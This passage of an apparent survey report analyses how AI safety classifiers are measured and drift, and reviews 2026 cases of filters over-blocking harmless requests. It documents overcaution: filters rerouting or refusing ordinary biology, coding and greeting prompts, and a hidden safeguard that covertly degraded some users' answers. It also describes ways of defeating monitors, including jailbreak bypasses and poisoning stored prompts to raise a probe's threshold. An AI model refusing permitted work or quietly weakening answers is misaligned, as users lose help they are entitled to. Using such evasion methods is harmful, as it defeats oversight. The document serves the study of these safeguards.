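If reviewers wrongly label one in 10,000 harmless exchanges as harmful, they will on average produce one false find in the lowest band, which adds 9,485 nonexistent misses to the estimate. The developer should therefore have several experts check each find in that band. Reviewers are also likely to overlook harmful exchanges, because a successful attack is often disguised well enough to get a low score, and the disguise may fool them too.

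The higher bands give more reliable information, which helps the developer set the threshold. In the example, lowering the threshold to include the next band would catch about 1,000 more harmful exchanges and block about 99,000 more harmless ones. By Elkan's rule, that is worth doing only if a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false block. The developer can decide this without knowing how much harm is in the lowest band.

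A developer can also rescore a large random sample of low-scoring traffic with a more capable model, which can be slower because no user is waiting for an answer. People then read only the exchanges that model flags, which greatly reduces their work. This method can't find exchanges that both systems miss, so it undercounts the classifier's misses.

### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can send a filter their own prompts and count the blocks, as RefusalBench did, but they can't tell how often real users send such prompts, what share of live flags is correct, or whether the company has ever sampled its low-scoring traffic. To check a claim about recall, they would need a random sample of unflagged exchanges with their scores, and permission to label them independently. User privacy is a serious obstacle, though an auditor could work inside the company and publish only totals.

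Some outside review already takes place. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on threats and safeguards every three to six months, and independent parties can review the reports (Anthropic, 2026). Its bounties can uncover misses, but they don't measure how many harmless users the filter blocks.

The EU's Digital Services Act could subject ChatGPT to a yearly external audit. According to KPMG, the act requires one for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026) reported in April that the European Commission was considering whether to classify ChatGPT as a large search engine, because its user numbers had passed that threshold. The audit would test compliance with the act, which doesn't necessarily require measuring the errors of a filter for weapons or hacking.

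In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. The agreement carries out an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

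The announced controls mainly address what models do on their own. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That describes a model breaking into a computer system unprompted, rather than a classifier missing a harmful request or blocking a harmless one. An auditor hired to "monitor model safety" could also examine classifiers, but the announced terms don't require companies to disclose miss rates or false positive rates.

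Much will depend on the contracts. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. A company would keep the commitment whether it let its auditor sample unflagged traffic or showed the auditor only written procedures.

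## How error rates change over time

An audit measures a classifier's errors during one period, but those errors may be quite different a few months later. Four kinds of change can cause this.

| What changes | Error likely to rise | How the developer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Users send new kinds of request | Either | People label a fresh sample of traffic |
| The guarded model answers differently | Either | The same stored prompts get different scores |
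| The developer rewrites its policy, but the classifier lags behind | False positives if the rules get looser, misses if they get stricter | People relabel the test prompts under the new rules |
| Attackers learn | Misses | Red-teamers try recent attacks |

### Longer prompts and conversations

Users now give models whole code repositories and hold long conversations with them, but developers often train classifiers on short prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured how this mismatch affects probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their employer, Google DeepMind, used the findings when it added probes to Gemini.

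The team trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, and set every threshold using short prompts alone. To make long test prompts, it surrounded short requests with openly licensed code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to act as a classifier.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
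|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Maximum-score probe | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Probe the team selected | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The attention probe takes a weighted average over all the tokens, so a short harmful passage has little effect on the score of a long prompt. The maximum-score probe uses only the highest-scoring tokens. It caught every long attack, but a few odd tokens are enough to trigger it. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold by accident, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger the probe 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average,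 which largely avoids both problems. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

Multi-turn attacks remained difficult to detect even though the training data included some. The selected probe missed about three times as many of them as short attacks. It also flagged 11.5% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 6.7% of harmless single prompts on the subject. That difference could be due to chance, because the published rates suggest the team tested only 61 such conversations.

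A cascade in which the selected probe passed the 8% of requests with the least certain scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either model alone, although the error bars were wide. But the second stage can't correct a miss if the probe scores an attack as clearly harmless, because it never receives that request. It can also fail on long prompts. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 55.4% of the long attacks.

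### Agents and tool output

AI agents also read text that no user wrote, such as web pages and the output of programs. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on a curated set of violations and on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material an agent reads. The filter caught 85% of the violations but only 54% of the planted instructions. Its false positive rate was almost the same in both tests, at 9% and 10%, so a developer who relied on complaints about wrong blocks would not have noticed that the filter was missing more attacks.

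The 54% figure is rough because the benchmark seems to have supplied only 35 attacks. Some of the drop also occurs because Meta built Llama Guard to recognise harmful content, and a planted instruction to send a payment to the wrong account may contain none.

*AgentDoG* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma, which did well in the medical test described earlier, had a recall below 10% on records of agents at work. The paper suggests that many guard models do badly on such records partly because their developers trained them on short chats. One of its test sets, *ATBench* (2026), consists of complete records of users' requests, the agent's replies, its tool calls and the results. Each record has a single label, safe or unsafe, which doesn't show the step at which the agent went wrong. A guard model can therefore get a perfect score even if, in live use, it would have recognised the danger only after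 the agent had done the damage.

### When the guarded model changes

A new model may answer the same question in more detail, which changes what an output classifier reads. Probes are more vulnerable because an update also changes the activations they were trained on. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, then updated the models in up to twelve ways without retraining the probes. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money, lowered a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1% to 3% of cases, compared with 43% to 54% for fine-tuning.

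A probe can also fail while its AUROC stays nearly the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

That case involved replacing a raw Mistral model with its chat version, which a developer is unlikely to do underneath a live filter. Shire and Kim also tested eight updates from one instruction-trained version to another. Six changed the false positive rate by less than a factor of two, and one more than doubled it. The eighth, between two chat versions of Mistral, cut false positives by about 94% but halved recall, from 73.8% to 36.5%. Users would have seen fewer mistaken blocks and might have thought the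 filter had improved.

A classifier's error rates can change while its AUROC stays the same. Suppose its scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts and 75% of the harmful ones. If an update lowers every score by 1, the same threshold flags 0.04% of the harmless prompts and 37% of the harmful ones. AUROC doesn't change, because harmful prompts still outrank harmless ones just as often.

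*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports a more complete failure in safety classifiers that read a model's numerical representation of a text. The classifiers failed once simulated drift reached 1% to 2%, and at the largest drift tested, only 36% of their high-confidence decisions were correct. Such a failure is probably uncommon in practice, because this drift was artificial and the real updates that Shire and Kim tested barely affected how well the probes ranked prompts.

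Duan repaired every probe that needed it by mapping the new activations back to the old ones, and judged the repair by AUROC. Shire and Kim tried two versions of this repair, and one always left the false positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5. They got better results with a simpler method, which was to rescore a stored set of harmless prompts and reset the threshold so that the probe again flagged 1% of them.

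The stored prompts then need protection. In a set of 1,000, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score, so an attacker who adds ten high-scoring harmful prompts can raise it above the scores of almost all harmful requests. In Shire and Kim's test, this attack cut recall to below 2%.

### New rules and new versions

After a policy change, old and new error rates are comparable only if people relabel the test prompts. Shire and Kim left successive versions of Llama Guard out of their main comparison because Meta had changed the hazard categories as well as the model. Retraining can also cause new errors. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, notes that moderation models adapting to new policies may lose some of what they had learned.

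Outsiders can often see that a classifier's scores have changed, but not whether the provider rewrote its rules or just retrained the classifier. The best-documented case is Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) describe rescoring about 100,000 prompts in February 2023 that other researchers had scored by September 2020. The number scoring above the usual threshold of 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Nobody had relabelled the prompts, so the comparison doesn't show whether Perspective was making fewer false positives or more misses.

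The change affected research that relied on the old scores. HELM, a benchmark that compares language models, was only about six months old, but rescoring its stored answers changed the toxicity results of 13 of its 37 models. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. A published method for making models less toxic fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on a measure of worst-case toxicity, although its text was the same. A competing method scored only with the newer version would have had an unfair advantage.

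*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Jigsaw had retrained it without publishing a change log or letting users stay on an older version, and researchers often chose thresholds study by study without explaining them. Publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media also built Perspective into their comment systems. If a site held back comments above a fixed score, an update like the one Pozzobon and colleagues detected could have made it publish many more comments. Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026, after which nobody will be able to use it to rescore old texts. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts.

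General-purpose models used as moderators have changed in a similar way. *Watch Your Language* (2023) gave the same Reddit comments and instructions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. Median recall fell from 63% to 40%, and median precision rose from 75% to 83%. *SLM-Mod* (2024) compared the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o and found that recall fell from 55.7% to 44.7%, while precision rose from 73.6% to 76.3%. If about half the comments broke the rules, as these figures and the published accuracy suggest, the false positive rate fell from about 20% to 14%. The August version missed 2,166 comments that the May version had moderated correctly. In both cases, the newer version wrongly flagged fewer comments but missed more violations, which moderators hadn't chosen.

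### Attackers who learn

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a detector goes out of date as new attacks appear. They sorted 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023 by date and trained a detector on the first month's data. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Weekly retraining largely prevented this. The detector labelled each week's new prompts itself, and the researchers retrained it on those labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% without new human labels. The method works when new attacks resemble old ones. If an attack is so unusual that the detector labels it harmless, retraining could reinforce that error.

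Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, so a fixed filter on a commercial service might go out of date faster than this one did.

### Did Google tighten Gemini's filters in August 2026?

*Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (The AI Downside, 2026) claims that an update to the Gemini app around August 26 made its filters much stricter. The blog cites a fall in the app's Play Store rating from 4.66 to 3.86, a blocked question about converting a document to Markdown, and users who couldn't get help with fiction. Google does not appear to have confirmed a change to the filters, and the release notes mentioned only improvements from its models.

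Some of the evidence is older than the update. The blog cites complaints that AI Studio, Google's site for developers, was erasing answers partway through. A forum thread about this, *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, had 219 replies by May 15, according to a list beneath a post by Balinor, a forum user. It had 322 by November 20, but some users posted daily reminders, so the reply count overstates the number of people affected. The blog also relies on 26 tests by one user, which it dates both to August 9, before the update, and to September 9, after the blog post was published.

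The complaints are good evidence that some users had requests blocked that they thought should have gone through. They don't show how often this happened or whether it became more common in August, because nobody counted the harmless requests that went through. The rating is also a poor measure of false positives, since people mark an app down for usage limits or worse writing too. For an all-time average to fall from 4.66 to 3.86, the app would have needed new ratings equal to at least 28% of all its earlier ones, even if every new rating was one star, so the lower figure probably reflects recent reviews. Testing the claim would have required sending the same harmless prompts through the app before and after the update.

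A user in the forum thread quotes the head of AI Studio as saying that its visible filter settings date from early Gemini models and are "no longer applicable in most cases". If the quotation is accurate, a developer who turns these filters off may still be blocked by other filters that have no visible setting.

### Monitoring for drift

The flag rate is the easiest figure to track, but it can stay constant while both kinds of error get worse. This can happen when attackers find a way past a classifier in the same months that a model update raises the scores of harmless requests, because the extra false positives can offset the attacks that are no longer flagged.

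| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful exchanges | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 900 | 500 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 100 | 500 |
| Flag rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.5% |

People who review flagged exchanges would see precision fall from 90% to 50%, but precision could also fall because fewer users were attempting harm. Where harm is rarer, the flag rate can stay nearly the same even if the errors don't cancel out. If only ten of the 100,000 exchanges were harmful and the classifier caught five instead of nine, the flag rate would fall by 0.004 percentage points.

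Developers can check whether the system itself has changed by sending it the same labelled prompts after every update, so that a new result can't be due to different users. Measuring a low false positive rate directly takes a large sample, but Shire and Kim estimated it from the mean and spread of all the scores, which they used to work out how many would cross the threshold. This check caught about 92% of the cases in which an update had at least doubled or halved the false positive rate, compared with 2% for a check based on AUROC. It raised a false alarm in about 10% of the other cases.

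Some of the difference between versions is noise. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) studied GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as graders of other models' work. When GPT-5.5 scored the same items twice, its selection of the top 30% changed by 18.2%. The selection changed by 27.3% between the two models, so the new version accounted for about nine points of the change. Adjusting the scores with a fixed set of items that both versions had graded cut their disagreement over which items passed from 32.7% to 19.1%. If a classifier's scores vary between runs, running each version more than once helps a developer separate noise from real change.

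A fixed test set doesn't include new user behaviour, so the developer also needs people to label a fresh random sample of traffic at regular intervals. If errors rise in the fresh sample but not on the fixed set, the traffic has probably changed. If they rise on both, the model or the classifier is a more likely cause. Harmful content is rare in a random sample, so the developer has to test for misses separately, using recent attacks from red-teamers and bounty programs.

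A dated log of changes to the threshold, policy, classifier and guarded model helps explain a sudden jump in either measure. The log should also record where each change took effect. Anthropic says it updated its biology classifier on its own services on August 6, 2026, with Amazon Bedrock and other cloud platforms to follow. Until those platforms received the update, the same question sent to the same model could have produced different results depending on the platform.

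## Two cases of over-blocking: Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI began rerouting some users of its coding tool Codex to an older model when its monitors flagged possible hacking. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that rerouted almost every question about biology. Both companies expected their filters to block some harmless work, and both changed their rules within a few months.

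### Fable 5's first days

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. According to Anthropic's launch post, the classifiers rerouted most requests about biology and chemistry, not only those that looked dangerous.

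Users began complaining at once, and Claburn (2026) collected several of their complaints for The Register in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus at the start of nearly every session, including one where he typed only "hello!" Another user couldn't get help editing a security architect's résumé. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that the word "cancer" triggered the biology filter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that asking "What is protein?" also triggered a switch to the weaker model, though Fable 5 was answering the question normally by the time the article appeared.

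These blocks had different causes. The protein question was harmless, but it was about biology, so blocking it followed Anthropic's launch policy. No policy covered the greeting, but the classifiers also read background text such as memory, so something other than "hello!" may have triggered the block. Famulare ruled out files and tool output, but he doesn't mention memory in the part of his report that Claburn quotes.

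### What the launch figures measure

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.05% on an earlier system, but they counted queries, not sessions. If flags are independent, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.05% of queries at 100 queries per session, and to about 0.5%, ten times the earlier rate, at ten queries per session.

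The 5% also includes correct flags. Anthropic did not immediately answer The Register's request for refusal figures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that independent testers found much higher rates on some kinds of work.

| Who measured | Material | Share refused or rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early user sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Ten tests of useful work | About 8% of tasks |
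| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

The third figure is uncertain, because the pass rates published with it fit a share closer to 15%.

Vals AI scored the model twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The score on its overall index barely fell, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Since the first score includes the refused questions that Opus got right, the filters must have refused at least about 38% of the GPQA Diamond questions. Scientists would probably have run into the filters far more often than people who used Fable 5 for office work.

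### Why Anthropic did not wait

Anthropic wrote in August that a narrower biology filter would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months, and that a broad one let people in other fields use it in the meantime. The company had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Its launch post said it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell better than specialized protein models did. That skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

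Anthropic also had a commercial reason to hurry. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier.

Sending flagged questions to Opus 4.8 makes the argument for an early launch fairly strong. A biologist whose question was flagged got an answer from the model she would have used anyway if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back. The launch made little difference to her, while a programmer could use Fable 5 weeks earlier. The argument is weaker for developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, where a flagged request produced no answer unless they had set up a fallback. The argument also assumes that Anthropic could not have built a narrower filter in time, which outsiders can't check.

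Some critics objected to the restrictions themselves. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress and leaves humanity worse off. His objection supports wider access to Fable 5 rather than a later launch, since a delay would also have kept the model from biologists. Others criticized the filters' precision, including Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before. He praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman.

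### The safeguard that users could not see

The hidden safeguard on requests about building frontier language models drew the strongest criticism. According to the system card passage that Willison quotes, the safeguard could rewrite the user's prompt, shift the model's internal activations or make small changes to its weights.

Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations, which implies a heavy effect on those organizations. If they sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the safeguard would have weakened at least 30% of their answers. If they sent ten times the average, it would still have weakened at least 3%.

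Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the policy was meant to avoid helping other developers build powerful models without adequate safeguards. Goldman reports three objections. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, replied that Anthropic would still use its own best model for such research, so the technology would advance anyway and Anthropic would gain power over everyone else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert objected to losing access without being told. Making the filter visible addresses the concern about secrecy but not the concerns about competition.

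Anthropic backed down within two days and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it explained that it had originally hidden the safeguard because users can probe a visible one, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one could be narrower and cause very few false positives. The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of restrictions.

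### The bypass report and the suspension

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government responded to the Amazon bypass by barring foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would halt almost every new release. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), presents the government's side. Officials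 described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner", and the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. According to CNAS, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

Anthropic later tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. This is good evidence that those answers gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what else the method might have unlocked, because a method that gets past the filter for an easy flaw might also work for a hard one.

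The government had some reason to worry about Fable 5's defenses more generally. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that, in a brief test, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak for long agent tasks. CNAS reports that the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agent tasks within days.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 after about 18 days offline. Anthropic's other models had stayed available. If traffic had been steady, the suspension would have moved as many sessions to other models as a year of the launch filters at the 5% rate. The reported miss that led to the suspension therefore caused far more over-blocking than the classifiers themselves.

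The classifier that Anthropic added in response to Amazon's report flagged routine coding more often. Anthropic published no figure for the extra false positives, and the 99% success rate it reported applies only to the method Amazon described.

### What the cyber filter is meant to block

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of the cyber requests that Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block.

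| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized attacks that test a company's defenses, exploit development | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
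| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, installing patches, studying how malware works | Allow, though the safety margin may catch some |

The new classifier's extra flags on debugging therefore fell on work that Anthropic explicitly classes as benign.

The list also gives the classifier a difficult task. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find software flaws that other widely available models can find, but not flaws that only it can find. A user who submits code may not know which kind it contains, and the classifier may be unable to distinguish them. The correct classification can also change when a competitor releases a better model.

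### Grading the severity of a bypass

The dispute over the Amazon report lasted more than two weeks partly because nobody had an agreed way to grade a bypass. Anthropic therefore drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a bypass on four criteria:

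- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the method.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

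Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass would have been severe if it had let a model find this flaw before anyone else could. Today ordinary scanners detect the flaw, so the same result would give an attacker nothing and score zero.

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass is right, the bypass would probably also score CJS-0, because much weaker models gave the same answers. Someone who suspected that the method could also reveal harder flaws would give it a higher score. So the scale makes the disagreement clearer but doesn't resolve it, and a developer that scores its own product has an interest in a low score.

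Adding the scores can also give very different cases the same total. A secret method that gives experts a major new ability but works on only one flaw and takes great skill to use could score 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4. A method that is slightly useful, slightly broad, fairly hard to use and fairly hard to find could score 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. To separate the two, assessors would have to use their power to raise the level.

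CNAS proposed a similar four-part assessment a few days before the controls ended. It also covers how much a bypass unlocks, how widely it works and how many people can obtain it, but its fourth criterion is whether the bypass works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long agent task. The larger difference is that CNAS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to run the process, reproduce each reported bypass and test it on other companies' models. That would have addressed the central question in the Amazon case without relying on Anthropic's word.

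Neither proposal grades false positives. A developer could grade them too, by how much work they stop, how many people they affect and whether those people can get help another way.

### The narrower biology filter

The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Afterwards, people could ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

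If the requests the new version released were harmless, as Anthropic intended, at least 85% of the launch filter's biology fallbacks in the test traffic had been unnecessary. By Anthropic's later standard, the launch filter's precision in biology was therefore at most about 15%. This assumes that the new version didn't also start missing harmful requests, and Anthropic published no miss rate.

Professional biologists gained much less. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The average fallback rate could fall by 85% with almost no change for these biologists. If they had accounted for 10 of every 100 fallbacks and all 10 remained, they would account for two-thirds of the 15 left.

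Anthropic defends the remaining restriction by saying that useful and dangerous work can look the same. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The company plans to admit professional researchers through trusted access.

Anthropic loosened its cyber filters later and less evenly. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. On its help page, Anthropic still tells users of all three Fable models to expect high fallback rates on offensive security work.

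### Codex and the flagged account

OpenAI had faced a similar choice four months before Fable 5. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as having high cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on February 5, warned that new monitors might affect developers and security professionals while OpenAI adjusted them. It gave the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from the code's owner or from someone planning to attack it.

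OpenAI expected the rerouting to GPT-5.2 to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and acknowledged that the monitors might sometimes flag work unrelated to security. Users could report mistakes, but they still had to join the trusted access program to return to the newer model.

The rerouting was also partly hidden at first. OpenAI had added a notice only to an early test version of Codex's command-line program, and promised to extend it to other versions within days. API request logs showed which model had answered, but someone using another version of Codex could have received weaker answers without noticing the change.

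Judging accounts instead of single requests can help a developer catch someone who spreads an attack over many innocent-looking messages, but it can also multiply the effect of a false positive. Suppose a programmer sends 350 requests a week, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag. If OpenAI rerouted only the flagged requests, 0.1% of the programmer's work would go to the older model. If it rerouted the whole account for the next 350 requests after a single flag, about 30% of the work would go there. Requiring three flags within 350 requests would cut the share to about 0.6%, but in practice flags often occur close together, so the requirement would protect the programmer less than this. OpenAI has not published how many flags it requires.

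OpenAI's later rules for GPT-5.6 only partly carried out its plan to move to request-level checks. A suspicious request now usually causes a delay, and the user can choose to retry with a faster, weaker model. OpenAI says this option won't switch models without telling the user. But if many of an account's requests look risky, OpenAI can still apply extra checks to everything sent from that account to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, including questions unrelated to biology or security.

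Those account-level checks are temporary, but they have no fixed length, and new flags can extend them. OpenAI also planned to share them between Codex and ChatGPT, so a programmer's security work could slow down an unrelated conversation. A thumbs-down on an answer doesn't lift the checks. A user who keeps getting blocked has to send the support team details such as the exact message, the time and a description of the task. Still, a false positive now often just delays the user, whereas in February it could make them lose access to the model.

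### What complaints can prove

Famulare's report is good evidence that Fable 5 could reroute a session containing almost nothing, and OpenAI's rules show how one person's flagged requests can affect their other work, but neither shows how often this happens. Claburn cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million Claude users. If the filters blocked one in 10,000 of them over something trivial, 1,800 to 3,000 people would have reason to complain, enough to fill a bug tracker even though 99.99% had no such problem.

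The developers' admissions are stronger evidence of over-blocking than the volume of complaints. Before most people had tried Fable 5, Anthropic said that its filters were stricter than ideal, and its later 85% cut gives a rough idea of how much stricter. OpenAI published no comparable figure for Codex, so there is no good way to tell which company blocked more harmless work.

It is also unclear from the two cases whether the broad filters did more good than harm, because neither company has published an estimate of how much harmful use they prevented. By Elkan's rule, a precision of 15% is justified if a miss is at least about six times as bad as a false block, and giving help with a biological weapon seems easily that bad. But most of the exchanges that Anthropic counted as harmful or dual-use in biology were probably legitimate research, so the share of blocked exchanges that would have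 led to harm was far lower than 15%.

These were also unusually prominent launches of unusually capable models. Other products may have better filters, or their users may have fewer ways to notice a mistake.

### Hidden or visible blocks

Anthropic's reason for hiding its safeguard was sound but limited. An attacker who sees a block knows that the attempt failed and can more easily search for one that works. The developer may respond by widening the filter, which gives honest users more false positives. The filter can be narrower if attackers can't tell when it has acted.

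But secrecy protects less than it seems to. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in its system card, and the people it most wanted to stop were probably the ones best able to detect hidden degradation. A rival laboratory with a large budget could measure the quality of Fable 5's answers over thousands of tasks, which a graduate student with one failed experiment could not do.

An ordinary user can rarely tell why an answer is bad. If 5% of normal answers are poor and the safeguard weakens another 0.03%, the safeguard causes only about 0.6% of all poor answers. At an organization where it weakens 30% of answers, it causes about 90% of the poor ones. Most users who suspected sabotage would therefore be wrong, though those at such an organization would usually be right, and none of them could prove it or appeal.

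The developer loses information too. Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard to produce very few false positives, but the people it affected had no way to tell the company when it was wrong. Benchmark results also become unreliable, because testers can't separate a model's real weaknesses from those the developer introduced deliberately. Even Fable 5's visible fallbacks made testing somewhat harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded them in a separate log, which testers had to search to find out which model had answered.

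Later events weaken the claim that a visible filter must be broad. By September, Anthropic listed its visible filter for frontier model development among its filters with the lowest false positive rates, along with those for biology and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic gave no numbers, and building a precise filter may have taken those three months. But users no longer had to guess whether a filter was limiting the model's answers.

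Anthropic has since started charging for requests in those three categories even if the classifier blocks them before the model writes anything, as another way to discourage probing. Someone who sends thousands of test messages has to pay for them, but a biologist also pays for a harmless question that the filter blocks by mistake.

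## Misuse the filters missed and traffic they never checked

A classifier that is accurate on everything it reads can still fail to prevent harm if some traffic never reaches it or people mishandle what it flags. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed a serious example of the first problem, and OpenAI disclosed a serious example of the second. Anthropic also described several cases of worrying research that are hard to count as errors of either kind.

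### Eleven months without a biology filter

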